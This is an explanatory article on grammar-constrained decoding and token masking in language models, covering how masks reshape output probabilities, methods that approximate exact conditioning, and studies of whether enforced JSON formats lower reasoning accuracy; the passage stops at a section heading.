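# Grammar-constrained decoding and token masking: does a mask suppress a model's thoughts or change which thoughts it has?

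## What happens in a language model when a token is forbidden?

Grammar-constrained decoding makes a language model produce only text that fits a set format. A language model is a neural network that writes in tokens, each a word or part of a word. Before writing each token, it computes a probability for every token that could come next. The software running the model then works out which tokens would break the format, sets their probability to zero and draws the next token from the rest. Engineers use the method mostly when another program has to read the output. In JSON, a format web services use to exchange data, a missing brace can make a whole reply unusable. The same method can also restrict a model to one language or a short list of answers.

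Grammar-constrained decoding ensures that every token fits the format, but its effect on the model is harder to describe. Suppose a model is about to write "It depends" and the format permits only "yes" or "no". The software may have stopped the model from expressing an answer it had already formed, or that answer may never have formed. Psychology and philosophy bear on this question, but engineering comes first because it determines how much of "It depends" is present in the model when the software forbids "It".

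### One step of generation

A model works with a fixed vocabulary, typically 50,000 to 100,000 tokens according to Krishnamurthy's (2026) mathematical review, *LLMs as High-Dimensional Nonlinear Autoregressive Models with Attention*. A common word such as "democracy" can be a single token, while a fragment such as "happi" is used in several words.

At each step, the network first looks up a long list of numbers for each token in the text so far (4,096 numbers in Meta's Llama 3). A stack of layers then transforms these lists one layer at a time. The list for a given position at a given layer is called a hidden state. Inside each layer, a mechanism called attention carries information between positions. It compares the hidden state at the current position with those at earlier positions and adds up their contents, weighted by how well they match. Attention never draws on later positions, so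 later text cannot change the hidden states of an earlier position.

The model multiplies the last layer's hidden state at the last position by one more matrix to produce a raw score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by raising the number e to the power of each one and dividing each result by the total. In Krishnamurthy's example, which has a vocabulary of three, the logits after "The dog chased" are 2.0 for "cat", 1.0 for "ball" and 0.1 for "car", and softmax gives 0.659, 0.242 and 0.099. The software draws one token at random according to these probabilities, appends it to the text and repeats the process. Each run of the network from input to scores is called a forward pass, so a reply of 500 tokens takes about 500 forward passes.

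### The mask

A token mask is a list of tokens forbidden at one step. The software applies it after the model computes the logits and before a token is sampled, replacing each forbidden token's logit with minus infinity. Since e to the power of minus infinity is zero, softmax then gives that token zero probability. The other tokens keep their logits, and their probabilities rise in proportion to make up the total. In Krishnamurthy's example, forbidding "cat" raises "ball" to 0.71 and "car" to 0.29, so "ball" is still about two and a half times as likely as "car".

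Papers write the mask differently, which can be confusing. *Efficient Guided Generation for Large Language Models* (Willard and Louf, 2023) writes it as a row of zeros and ones multiplied into the model's output, and *GRID* (2026), which describes a system for generating database queries, keeps that notation. Multiplying works on probabilities but would fail on logits, because zero is an ordinary logit (e to the power of zero is one), so the code in *GRID* fills in minus infinity instead. *Automata-Based Steering of Large Language Models for Diverse Structured Generation* (2025) writes the mask more neatly, as a vector with zero for each valid token and minus infinity for each invalid one.

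Ordinary sampling code often masks tokens too, keeping only the few with the highest scores. Krishnamurthy reproduces the lines that do this in nanoGPT, a small teaching implementation. That cutoff removes only low-scoring tokens, whereas a grammar mask doesn't depend on the scores and can remove the highest-scoring token.

A mask also differs from a format request, which is an instruction in the prompt to answer in a given format. Prompts and extra training change how probable tokens are but leave all of them possible. A mask makes the forbidden tokens impossible to select. *Decode-Time Grammars* (2026) says that a mask's guarantees concern "what the decoder can emit, not what the model prefers."

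### From a grammar to a mask

The software must compute a new mask at every step because the allowed tokens depend on the text so far. In JSON, almost any token is allowed inside a quoted string, but very few are allowed just after the closing quotation mark. The brute-force approach adds each token in the vocabulary, in turn, to the text so far and checks the result against the grammar. According to *GRID*, this requires parsing the whole text once for every candidate token at every step.

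Researchers had constrained model output for years before 2023, first to force particular words into machine translations and later to keep database queries valid. Willard and Louf showed how to do most of the computation in advance, and current tools build on their method. For simple patterns they used a finite automaton, a machine that moves between a fixed set of numbered states as it reads characters. Their example is a pattern for decimal numbers (some digits, perhaps a point, perhaps more digits) with a vocabulary of five strings: "A", ".", "42", ".2" and "1". The automaton cannot read "A" from its starting state, so the mask forbids only that string. If the model then samples ".2", the number has its decimal point, and only "42" and "1" may follow. If the model samples "1" instead, a decimal point is still allowed, so the mask doesn't change.

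Because the states and the vocabulary are both finite, the software can run every token from every state once, before generation begins, and store the results in a table. Making a mask is then a lookup, and the average time it takes does not grow with the size of the vocabulary.

Real formats nest objects inside lists inside other objects, and each opening bracket needs its own closing bracket. A finite automaton cannot keep track of unlimited nesting, so for these formats Willard and Louf used a pushdown automaton, which adds a stack. The parser puts open brackets on the stack and removes them as they close. Tokens complicate parsing because their boundaries don't always match those of the grammar. When writing the Python line "def foo():", a model might produce "f" and then "oo(", a single token that finishes the function's name and opens its list of arguments. The parser therefore has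 to be able to stop partway through a name and resume. The same string can also be split into tokens in more than one way. *Grammar-Constrained Decoding for Structured NLP Tasks without Finetuning* (2023) gives the example of three opening brackets in a row.

*XGrammar* (Dong, Ruan and colleagues, 2024) made grammar-constrained decoding fast enough for everyday use with nested grammars. For each state of the grammar, the engine sorts the vocabulary beforehand into tokens that are always valid, tokens that are never valid, and tokens whose validity depends on the stack. Only the last group needs checking during generation, and in the paper's example it contains 1,134 of about 128,000 tokens. *XGrammar-2* (Li, Dong and colleagues, 2026) rebuilt the engine for models that call dozens of outside tools. It compiles parts of a grammar only when the text reaches them, and it recognises tags that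 switch the grammar on and off within a reply, so a developer can leave a model's reasoning free and constrain only the answer. The open-source serving programs vLLM and SGLang now include the engine.

XGrammar computes the mask on the CPU while the GPU runs the forward pass, and combines the two results only at sampling. The mask for a given step therefore doesn't affect the network's computation at that step. Given the same text so far, the network would have produced the same hidden states and logits without a grammar. Willard and Louf also applied their masks only at this stage. They suggested, as possible later work, moving masks up into the network to save computation on tokens that could never be produced.

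### A question that permits only "yes" or "no"

Suppose a user asks a model a question, and a schema (a machine-readable description of the permitted output) allows only "yes" or "no". Without the schema, the model would probably hedge.

| Next token | Probability before the mask | Probability after the mask |
|---|---|---|
| "It" (opening "It depends") | 0.70 | 0 |
| "Unclear" | 0.20 | 0 |
| "yes" | 0.06 | 0.60 |
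| "no" | 0.04 | 0.40 |

Before masking, the two permitted tokens had a total probability of 0.10. Reddy, Walker and colleagues (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs*, call this total the feasible mass, α. Masking divides each permitted token's probability by α, so "yes" goes from 0.06 to 0.60 and "no" from 0.04 to 0.40. They measure how far the mask shifts the distribution by the natural logarithm of 1/α, which is 2.3 here and would be zero if the model already put all its probability on valid tokens.

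The output shows none of this. A second model that gives "yes" 0.60 and "no" 0.40 without a mask would produce the same answers at the same rates as the masked model. A user who reads "yes" can't tell whether the model was inclined to commit itself or had put nine-tenths of its probability on not doing so before the mask was applied. The software could reveal the difference by recording α at each step.

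However, Reddy and colleagues point out that a low α often reflects formatting, so it need not mean that the model would have given a different answer. A model about to write "The answer is 14" gives little probability to an opening brace, whatever the answer. In the yes/no case, some of the probability might go to "Yes" with a capital letter, and masking that token would change nothing of substance. "It" and "Unclear" are different, because replies that start with them would probably disagree with both permitted answers.

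The example uses hard masking, which removes the forbidden tokens at each step and rescales the probabilities of the rest. The parser looks ahead only to check that some valid text could follow each token it allows. It doesn't account for how probable that text is under the model, and over a long reply this changes the relative probabilities of whole texts.

### What exists when the mask acts

By the time the mask removes "It", the forward pass over the question has finished. The model has computed hidden states for every position in the question at every layer, and a score for every token in the vocabulary, with "It" scoring highest.

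That score is for the single token "It", which might have begun "It depends", "It is" or "It was". The label in the table is a guess about what would have followed. To get the next word, the software would have to append "It" to the text, run another forward pass with "It" as input, and draw again. Because the mask forbids "It" here, that pass never runs, and the network never computes hidden states for "It" at this position or scores for "depends" as the word after it. The same is true of every later word in that reply.

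The masked continuation is the text the model would have produced if the software had allowed the forbidden token. Usually each token is drawn at random, so allowing "It" could have led to a range of replies, some more likely than others. An experimenter can sample from that range by running the model again without the mask, but these runs are new computations and don't recover anything left over from the masked run.

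Some software first draws a token from the unmasked distribution and then has the parser check it, which *Guiding LLMs The Right Way* (2024) calls opportunistic masking. "It" can then be drawn, but the parser rejects it. If the software responds by drawing again under the full mask, the odds are the same as if it had applied the mask from the start. The first draw gives "yes" 6 percent of the time and "It" 90 percent of the time. After "It" is rejected, the second draw gives "yes" 60 percent of the time, so the total probability of "yes" is 0.06 + 0.90 × 0.60 = 0.60. The rejection comes before the next forward pass, so "It" never becomes input to the network, and the network never computes a continuation from it.

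Part of the computation survives the step. To avoid repeating work, the software stores two vectors, a key and a value, for each position at each layer. Later positions read this store, called the KV cache, through attention. When "yes" becomes the next input, the model attends to the position where "It" scored highest and reads the keys and values there. Each position attends only to itself and earlier positions, so the mask leaves those entries exactly as they would have been if "It" had been chosen.

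The cache does not hold the last layer's output, however. In Krishnamurthy's equations, each layer computes its keys and values from the output of the layer below, and there is no layer above the last one. The last layer's output produces the logits, and after that it can influence later steps only through the token that the software picks. *Text Generation Beyond Discrete Token Sampling* (Zhuang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes standard generation as passing on the sampled token and discarding the distribution it came from. The 0.70 for "It" is therefore discarded at the end of the step, with or without a mask.

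A "yes" forced by the mask has the same effect on the network as a "yes" sampled without it. In an unmasked run, the model would have sampled "yes" 6 percent of the time. The next forward pass would then have received the same token and cache as it does after masking, so it would have computed the same thing.

Zhuang and colleagues tested whether keeping the discarded distribution improves accuracy. At each step, they fed four models a blend of the sampled token and the full distribution, without retraining the models, and measured accuracy on four sets of problems in mathematics, science and programming. The blend did at least as well as ordinary generation in all 16 pairings of model and problem set, and raised accuracy by 1.8 percentage points on average. Feeding in the distribution without giving the sampled token its own weight made results worse in most cases. The gain is small, but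 it suggests that the probabilities of the unchosen tokens carry information that ordinary generation loses.

The lower layers' hidden states at the masked position, however, do feed the cache, so the architecture allows them to carry something like "the answer depends on circumstances" into later steps. Experiments are needed to determine whether they do.

### Censoring and shaping

Engineers describe masks in two ways. XGrammar's documentation page *Constrained Decoding* states that the technique "only affects the sampling stage" and does nothing when a model can already generate a correct response. Reddy and colleagues deny that the mask is a passive filter, because each forced token becomes part of the text from which the model continues. In one of their examples, the model must solve 3(2x − 1) = 81 and answer in JSON. Under the mask it output 27, which is the value of 2x − 1, not x.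 When it could first read an unconstrained draft of the solution, it output 14, which is correct. The example shows that an error under a mask can affect the answer as well as its formatting, but one equation isn't enough to tell whether the forced braces or the lack of room for working caused the error.

The documentation is right about any single step, since the logits are already fixed when the mask acts. Reddy and colleagues are right about a whole reply, since the choice of token changes the input to every later step. Neither description covers what the network had already formed when the mask acted, so two more terms are useful. Censoring means stopping a system from expressing content it has already formed, and shaping means changing which content it forms.

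On the censoring reading of the yes/no case, the network's hidden states already contained something like "it depends", and the mask kept it out of the text. On the shaping reading, the network had only a high score for "It" and, at most, a disposition to go on in a certain way. The hedge would have formed in later forward passes, but those never ran because the text continued from "yes" instead. Someone who could read the hidden states at the moment of masking should find the hedge if the censoring reading is correct, but not if the shaping reading is. The answer may vary from case to case. A network might settle on a name several words before it is due, and a mask that blocked the name would then be censoring it. It is much harder to believe that the third paragraph of an essay already exists when a mask blocks the essay's first word.

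## How does masking change the probability of whole texts?

At any single step, hard masking preserves the relative probabilities of the permitted tokens, as it did with "yes" and "no", but it generally doesn't preserve the relative probabilities of whole valid texts. Exact conditioning does. The simplest way to condition exactly is to let the model write many complete texts freely and throw away the invalid ones. If the model writes one valid text twice as often as another, it also turns up twice as often among those that remain. A string of three digits is long enough to show why hard masking can change these proportions.

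### Three binary digits

*Mitigating Bias in Locally Constrained Decoding via Tractable Proposals* (Dang, Song and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a model writes three digits, each 0 or 1 with equal probability, so each of the eight possible strings has probability 1/8. The format requires exactly one 1, which leaves 001, 010 and 100. Since the model is equally likely to write any of the three, exact conditioning gives each a probability of 1/3.

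Hard masking doesn't affect the first digit, because a valid string can start with either 0 or 1, so the software draws each with probability 1/2. If it draws 1, the string already has its only 1, so the mask forces two zeros and the result is 100. If it draws 0, the second digit is also unrestricted, so 001 and 010 each have probability 1/4.

| String | Unmasked model | Exact conditioning | Hard masking | Feasible masses multiplied |
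|---|---|---|---|---|
| 001 | 1/8 | 1/3 | 1/4 | 1 × 1 × 1/2 = 1/2 |
| 010 | 1/8 | 1/3 | 1/4 | 1 × 1 × 1/2 = 1/2 |
| 100 | 1/8 | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1 × 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4 |

The last column explains the one before it. At every step, masking divides the chosen token's probability by the feasible mass. Reddy and colleagues show that a text's probability under hard masking is therefore its original probability divided by the product of the feasible masses at each step. For 100, that is 1/8 divided by 1/4, or 1/2. A text therefore gains probability at every step where the model would probably have broken the format. Without the mask, the model breaks the format three times in four after a first 1, but only half the time after a first 0. The mask turns all of these failures into valid strings, and the only valid string that starts with 1 is 100.

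Masking can distort probabilities much more when strings are longer. *The Parser Already Knows* (Özgü, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with five random binary digits and a grammar that accepts only 00000 and any string starting with 1, which makes 17 valid strings. Exact conditioning gives 00000 a probability of 1/17. Hard masking gives it 1/2, because the first digit is 0 half the time and the mask then forces every remaining digit to be 0.

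### The rule for exact conditioning

Software could condition exactly one token at a time if it knew how likely each choice was to end well. Alpay and Senturk (2026), in *Attention Meets Reachability*, write this as a survival function, h. For any prefix (the text so far), h is the probability that the unmasked model, continuing from there, ends up with a valid text. The correct probability of the next token v is then:

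p(v given prefix and validity) = p(v given prefix) × h(prefix plus v) / h(prefix)

This is Bayes' rule. The numerator is the probability that the model writes v next and also finishes validly, and the denominator is the probability that it finishes validly. In the three-digit example, h is 3/8 at the start, 1/2 after a first 0 and 1/4 after a first 1. The first digit should therefore be 0 with probability (1/2 × 1/2) ÷ (3/8) = 2/3, and 1 with probability 1/3. After a first 0, both second digits have the same h, so the 2/3 splits evenly between them and each of the three strings has probability 1/3.

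Hard masking in effect sets h, the probability that the model will go on to reach a valid ending, to 1 for every allowed token. Alpay and Senturk prove that masking matches exact conditioning at a given step only when h is the same for all the allowed tokens. The two methods agree when the model is choosing between two field values that it would close correctly every time, but they differ when one allowed token nearly always leads to a valid ending and another hardly ever does.

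Computing h is impractical because it means adding up the probabilities of all valid continuations. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and 100 tokens still to write, there are about 10^470 continuations. Simpler probability models allow shortcuts that handle many continuations at once, but Park, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Grammar-Aligned Decoding*, point out that a neural network's probability for the last token can depend on every token before it, so the sum can't be split into manageable parts.

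The grammar alone can make h hard to compute. Nie, Meng and colleagues (2026) state in *Future Validity is the Missing Statistic* that computing h exactly is #P-hard for general context-free grammars, which allow nesting, even if the model draws every token independently of the others. This makes it at least as hard as counting all the solutions of a logical formula, for which nobody knows a fast general method. Trial runs can estimate h, but they take very long when valid texts are rare. On one task with balanced brackets, Nie and colleagues put the chance that Qwen3-8B would produce a valid string unaided at about one in ten million.

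The exact distribution is easy to compute when there are few enough valid texts to list. Nie and colleagues computed it for Qwen3-8B on JSON formats with between 3 and 24 valid strings, then compared it with the distribution from hard masking. They measured the gap by total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities of any one set of texts under the two distributions. It is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no overlap. The gap ranged from 0.17 to 0.68. The gap in the three-digit example is also 0.17, about the same as the smallest among these formats.

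### Distance from the unmasked model

The logarithm of 1/α, where α is the feasible mass, measures something else: how far masking takes the model from its own unmasked distribution. It is an instance of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. To compute this for a masked step, take each allowed token, find the natural logarithm of its probability after masking divided by its probability before, and average these logarithms using the probabilities after masking. Masking divides every allowed token's probability by the same α, so every logarithm equals ln(1/α), and so does their average. In the yes/no example:

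0.60 × ln(0.60/0.06) + 0.40 × ln(0.40/0.04) = ln 10 ≈ 2.30 nats

(A nat is the unit of information based on natural logarithms, about 1.44 bits.) Reddy and colleagues also show that no other distribution over the allowed tokens has a smaller divergence from the model's own, so hard masking makes the smallest change needed at each step to keep the output valid.

Making the smallest change at every step doesn't produce the smallest change overall. For a whole text, the divergence from the original model is the sum of ln(1/α) over the steps, averaged over the texts that masking produces. In the three-digit example, the sum is ln 2, or 0.69 nats, for 001 and 010, and ln 4, or 1.39 nats, for 100. Weighted by how often masking produces each text, the average is 1.04 nats. Exact conditioning has a divergence of only ln(8/3), or 0.98 nats. The difference of 0.06 nats is the divergence of hard masking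 from exact conditioning, and only this part comes from working one step at a time.

Low feasible mass is therefore weaker evidence of distortion than it appears. Suppose every valid reply starts with an opening brace, and the model gives that brace a probability of 1 percent. The mask shifts the model's distribution by ln 100, or 4.6 nats, at the first step. Exact conditioning requires the same shift, and the valid replies keep their relative probabilities. Reddy and colleagues treat low feasible mass as the main cause of errors under a mask, and starting from an unlikely brace may well hurt what follows. But any such harm comes from requiring the brace, so it would also occur under exact conditioning. The ranking of valid texts changes only when the product of the feasible masses along one text differs from the product along another. Reddy and colleagues also note this possibility.

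### Grammar-aligned decoding

Park and colleagues called sampling from the exactly conditioned distribution "grammar-aligned decoding", and showed the problem in a real model. When they asked Mixtral-8x7B to "generate a binary string that ends with a 1", it did so about 90 percent of the time. They then imposed the five-digit grammar that Özgü and colleagues later borrowed. Half of the valid strings that start with 1 also end with 1, so the model could still satisfy the prompt in many ways. Under hard masking, however, it ended its string with a 1 only 30 percent of the time. It was about equally likely to start with either digit, and if it started with 0, the grammar forced it to write 00000. In the paper's illustration of the model's probabilities, the model would write 00000 less than once in a billion attempts without the mask.

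Their remedy, adaptive sampling with approximate expected futures (ASAp), learns h from its own samples. It starts as ordinary hard masking, with h set to 1 for everything allowed. After each sample, it checks how much probability the model gave to forbidden tokens along the way and lowers its estimates of h accordingly. In the three-digit example, suppose the first sample is 100. The model put half its probability on a forbidden 1 at the second step and again at the third, so the estimate of h after a first 1 falls to 1/4, which is correct. The estimate after a first 0 is still 1, so the next string has only a one in five chance of starting with 1. Once 001 and 010 have also been sampled, all the estimates are exact and that chance rises to the correct one in three.

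Park and colleagues proved that the estimates converge on h in general, given enough samples, but the number needed varies greatly. They ran Mistral-7B on 36 problems in program writing and sentence parsing, with 2,000 samples for each. On one problem, ASAp produced a correct solution 1,588 times and hard masking 12 times. On another, where ASAp converged slowly, it was correct 69 times and hard masking 363 times, because hard masking's bias happened to favour the most likely answer. According to *Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy* (2025), ASAp can need thousands of samples before it starts to converge. *Approximately Aligned Decoding* (2024) explains that ASAp must encounter each error before it can allow for it, and the number of possible errors grows exponentially with the length of the text.

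### Faster corrections

Sequential Monte Carlo grows several partial texts, called particles, in parallel. According to Dang and colleagues, Loula and colleagues introduced its use with grammar masks in 2025. At each step the software extends every particle under the mask and weights it by the feasible mass at that step. It then redraws the whole set in proportion to the weights, so particles tend to drop out if the mask removed much of their probability. With many particles in the three-digit example, half start with 1 and half with 0. At the second step the feasible mass is 1/2 for the first group and 1 for the second. After redrawing, about a third start with 1, which is the correct share. A single particle gets no correction, because redrawing from a set of one always returns the same particle.

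Dang and colleagues tested this on Spider, a set of questions that a model must turn into database queries. With ordinary masks, Llama-3.1-8B answered 59.8 percent correctly with one particle and 67.2 percent with eight. Each particle draws its next token from a set of probabilities called a proposal. The number of particles needed depends on how good the proposals are, and Dang and colleagues improved them in two ways.

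The first is a mask that also accounts for the length limit. An ordinary mask lets a model keep opening braces until it has no room left to close them. In a test where the model had to call functions in JSON within 128 tokens, about 5 percent of outputs were still invalid with ordinary masks and four particles, compared with none with the new mask.

The second improvement is an estimate of h. Dang and colleagues trained a hidden Markov model, a much simpler kind of probability model, to imitate the language model's output. Software can compute the total probability of all the simpler model's valid endings exactly, and this total serves as a guide to the language model's own h. With eight particles, this raised accuracy on Spider to 69.1 percent, but the new mask alone had already reached 69.0 percent, so most of the gain on this task seems to be available without the hidden Markov model.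 With one particle, the method did worse than an ordinary mask (56.2 percent against 59.8). In the function-calling test, generation with the hidden Markov model took between 3 and 10 times as long as unconstrained generation, while either kind of mask added 10 percent or less.

Özgü and colleagues estimate h with less computation. The parser that computes the mask already tracks the text's position in the grammar, which helps predict whether the text will end validly. For each grammar, they let the language model write 1,000 texts freely and recorded the parser's state at every token and whether the finished text was valid. They then fitted a small statistical model to predict validity from the state and the candidate token. During generation, the software multiplies each allowed token's probability by this prediction.

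Across 14 grammars for short logical expressions, the average KL divergence between exact conditioning and the corrected method's output was a fifth to a quarter of its value under hard masking. The simplest version with full access to the parser's state took 2.5 seconds per text, compared with 3.0 for hard masking and 16.6 for ASAp. Results on four database queries were mixed, and hard masking came closest to exact conditioning on one of them.

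The comparison covered only the probabilities of valid texts that turned up among 1,000 unconstrained samples from the model. It would therefore miss a string like Mixtral's 00000, which the model almost never writes on its own but produces constantly under masking. As a result, the figures could understate the worst errors of both hard masking and the correction.

Getting closer to exact conditioning also doesn't necessarily produce better answers, because the model's ranking can be wrong, so some methods add other goals. *GrammarRL* (2026) tested a version of sequential Monte Carlo with ten particles and extra scores for faithfulness to the source text. On a task called Gloss, it scored 0.236, compared with 0.339 for taking the most likely allowed token at each step. Because of the extra scores, this didn't test exact conditioning alone, but it does show that redrawing particles can make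 results worse when the weights are poor.

### When tokens and grammar don't line up

All of this assumes that the mask forbids only tokens that would make the text invalid, but a carelessly built mask also forbids valid ones. Some tokens span more than one unit of the grammar, such as "oo(" in the Python example or, in JSON, a single token for a space followed by a quotation mark. *Guiding LLMs The Right Way* calls these bridge tokens. A mask that accepts only one grammar unit at a time rules them out. The model can still write the same characters with smaller tokens, but it may have learned to give those tokens very little probability, and then it drifts towards different text.

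In the paper's illustration, a model describes a person in JSON. Without constraints, it writes valid JSON that gives John Doe's age as 32 and then his gender. Under the naive mask, it uses tabs instead of spaces and gives his age as 35 and then his occupation. The unconstrained text was already valid, so a proper mask would not have changed it.

Fixed templates can cause the same trouble inside a word. A template supplied the field name "reasoning" to Mistral 7B as "reason" and "ing", but the model's preferred split was "re", "as", "o" and "ning". The text is the same either way, but the network receives different tokens and computes different hidden states.

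The paper's solution, DOMINO, works out in advance which sequences of grammar units each token can span, so the mask can allow bridge tokens. Given enough lookahead, it never forbids a token that could lead to a valid text. On a set of school mathematics problems, DOMINO raised Mistral 7B's accuracy from 31 percent under a naive mask to about 42 percent, the same as its unconstrained accuracy. Hard masking with DOMINO still isn't exact. The mask in the three-digit example never forbids a valid digit either, but the model still produces 100 half the time.

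### When the ranking reverses

In the three-digit example, hard masking separates strings that were equally likely. It can also put a less likely text ahead of a likelier one, as the yes/no question shows. The model gave "yes" a probability of 0.06 and "no" 0.04, but a valid reply must also stop after that word, and the model stops by generating a token that has its own probability. Suppose, using invented figures, that the model would stop after "yes" only 10 percent of the time, because it usually goes on to "yes, but only if", and would stop after "no" 90 percent of the time. The complete reply "yes" then has a probability of 0.06 × 0.10 = 0.006, and the complete reply "no" has a probability of 0.04 × 0.90 = 0.036. Without the mask, the model would reply with only "no" six times as often as with only "yes".

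Exact conditioning keeps that ratio and answers "no" 86 percent of the time. Hard masking draws the first word without considering how likely the reply is to stop there, then forces it to end, so it answers "yes" 60 percent of the time. The feasible mass at the first step is 0.10 whichever word is drawn, but at the second step it is 0.10 after "yes" and 0.90 after "no". With two valid replies, software could avoid the error by computing the probability of each complete reply and choosing between them in proportion to those probabilities.

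Exact conditioning measures how common each valid reply is among the valid replies the model would give anyway. Hard masking does not reliably measure even that. Most of its "yes" answers here are the first word of a qualified yes with the qualification cut off, so someone who took them for the model's preferred flat answer would have its preference backwards. Neither method shows what the model would write if the prompt told it to answer in one word, because an instruction changes the logits themselves.

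## Do required formats make models reason worse?

Since 2024, several studies have found that models get more answers wrong when asked for JSON, though developers usually assume the format affects only how an answer looks. The cause is hard to identify because developers normally both ask for JSON and enforce it with a mask. Exact conditioning corrects only the distortions that come from the mask, so if the request causes most of the extra errors, better decoding can't prevent them.

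### The first comparison

Tam, Wu and colleagues (2024) started the dispute with *Let Me Speak Freely?*, which compared ordinary prose replies with formatted replies produced in three ways. In two-step conversion, the model answers in prose and then rewrites the answer in the format. A format request tells the model to reply directly in JSON, XML or YAML, with one field for reasoning and one for the answer. JSON mode is a setting that several model providers offer, and Tam and colleagues assumed it works by masking.

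Their three reasoning tasks were GSM8K (school math word problems), Last Letter (joining the last letters of four names) and Shuffled Objects (tracking objects as people swap them). They tried nine wordings of each prompt because small differences in wording can change scores a lot. The table shows the average percentage of correct answers for three of their models.

| Model | Task | Prose | JSON request | JSON mode |
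|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | GSM8K | 76.6 | 49.3 | 29.9 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Last Letter | 56.7 | 25.2 | 1.8 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | GSM8K | 89.3 | 89.2 | 47.8 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | Last Letter | 65.4 | 77.0 | 0.7 |
| Llama 3 8B | GSM8K | 74.7 | 48.9 | 65.4 |
| Llama 3 8B | Last Letter | 70.1 | 28.0 | 7.6 |

Most models scored about as well with two-step conversion as with prose. On Shuffled Objects, requesting JSON raised Gemini's score from 58.2 to 65.1 percent but lowered Llama's from 27.0 to 15.7 percent.

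GPT-3.5 Turbo scored near zero on Last Letter in JSON mode because, in every reply, it wrote the answer field before the reasoning field. The score therefore shows only how well the model can answer without reasoning first. A mask built from a schema with the reasoning field first would have prevented this ordering.

Tam and colleagues later tested GPT-4o-mini with a feature that does enforce a full schema. Enforcing the schema scored higher than only requesting the format on all three tasks, with 91.7 percent against 87.2 on GSM8K, 86.1 against 84.7 on Last Letter and 81.8 against 81.5 on Shuffled Objects. Prose answers still scored higher on GSM8K, at 94.6 percent.

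Some of the other losses had little to do with reasoning. Claude 3 Haiku's GSM8K score fell from 86.5 percent in prose to 23.4 percent when it was asked for JSON, but 60 percent of its JSON replies failed to parse. Prompt wording also affected scores. GPT-3.5 Turbo averaged 25.2 percent on Last Letter, with a standard deviation of 29 points across prompts.

Required formats often helped with classification, where the model picks from a list. On DDXPlus, where the model diagnoses one of 49 diseases from a patient's profile, Gemini scored 41.6 percent when answering in prose, 60.3 percent when the prompt requested JSON, and 84.9 percent in JSON mode. Tam and colleagues suggest that restricting the possible answers reduces errors. But Llama classified financial texts less accurately in JSON mode than in prose.

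### Objections and reruns

Kurt, in *Say What You Mean*, replied on behalf of .txt, a company that develops software for grammar-constrained decoding and so has a commercial interest in the outcome. He mainly objected that the prompts weren't equal. In the JSON mode runs he examined, Llama 3's prompt included the instruction "You must use the tool" but didn't describe any tool, list the fields or mention JSON.

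He then reran the three tasks on Llama 3 8B with a prompt that explained the format and gave a matching example. With the same prompt in both conditions, the model scored 73 percent without a mask and 77 percent with one on Last Letter, 77 and 78 percent on GSM8K, and 41 and 44 percent on Shuffled Objects. The reruns are better evidence that masking did no harm than that it helped, because the differences are small. Last Letter has 150 questions, so four points is six answers, and the mask also ruled out some wrong answers by requiring exactly four capital letters.

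Kurt also objected to the grading. Tam and colleagues had used a second model, Claude 3 Haiku, to find the final answer in each reply. Kurt graded one set of their recorded Llama replies in three ways. A strict text pattern found the correct answer in 35 percent of the replies, Claude in 57 percent and a looser set of patterns in 61 percent. The strict pattern missed answers such as "AAA R", where Llama had the right letters but added a space. Much of the later argument about masks depends on whether such replies count as correct.

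Dylan Castillo, a developer, repeated Kurt's reruns in *Structured outputs can hurt the performance of LLMs* (2024). He noticed that on two of the tasks, Kurt's prompts for the unmasked condition had also asked for JSON, so he rewrote them to ask for plain text. Kurt's conclusion still held for Llama, with masked JSON doing about as well as plain text on GSM8K and slightly better on the other two tasks.

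It held only partly for GPT-4o-mini. Prose and masked JSON were close on GSM8K and Last Letter, but on Shuffled Objects prose scored 95.1 percent and masked JSON 89.8. When Castillo added three worked examples to the prompt, the gap widened, with prose at 92.7 percent and masked JSON at 65.9. Function calling and JSON mode, two other ways of getting JSON from the model, also did badly with the examples, scoring 69.5 and 62.6 percent. The loss therefore seems to come from answering in JSON, whichever method produces it.

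### Separating the request from the mask

*The Format Tax* (Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2026) measured the effects of the format request and the mask separately, which none of these comparisons was designed to do. It ran the same format-requesting prompt with and without a mask. The tests covered six models with openly available weights, which the researchers ran themselves, and four available only through their providers' interfaces. The formats were JSON, XML, Markdown and LaTeX. The reasoning tasks were competition mathematics (MATH-500), graduate-level science questions (GPQA-Diamond) and logic puzzles (ZebraLogic). A fourth task, WritingBench, tested open-ended writing.

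The researchers tried to grade the reasoning rather than the formatting, so they searched for an answer even in replies that broke the format. On MATH-500, their first automatic grader kept missing correct answers inside unfamiliar markup, so they replaced it with a language model that judged whether two answers were mathematically equal. This change alone cut the average loss in score from 10.1 points to 6.6.

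The table shows the results for the six open models, averaged over the three reasoning tasks and four formats. The second column gives the percentage of correct answers in prose, and the later columns give the change from that figure in percentage points.

| Model | Prose | Format request | Request and mask |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 67.1 | −5.8 | −8.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 62.5 | −6.6 | −8.7 |
| Olmo 3.1 32B | 72.7 | −0.9 | −2.3 |
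| Olmo 3 7B | 67.7 | −3.5 | −6.7 |
| SmolLM3-3B | 42.9 | −3.4 | −4.8 |
| Nemotron 3 Nano | 56.2 | −4.9 | −4.3 |

For the closest comparison, Lee and colleagues used prompts that included both the grammar and worked examples, and changed only the decoder. Requesting the format lowered scores by 3.9 points on average, and adding the mask lowered them by another 1.6. Of the 72 combinations of model, task and format, 39 showed a statistically significant effect. In 36 of these, the loss appeared with the request alone. The mask had a significant effect in 15 combinations but was the sole cause in only 3.

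Some losses were larger than the average. On MATH-500 in JSON, SmolLM3-3B lost 11.9 points with the request alone and 22.8 with both the request and the mask. In XML, adding the mask lowered the scores of five of the six models on the same problems by a further 4 to 8 points. The XML grammar may be part of the reason. It forbids "<" and ">" inside the reasoning field, because XML uses them for tags, so a model working under the mask couldn't write an ordinary inequality. This can't be the whole explanation, since the JSON grammar had no such ban and its mask lowered scores about as much.

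### Why a request costs accuracy

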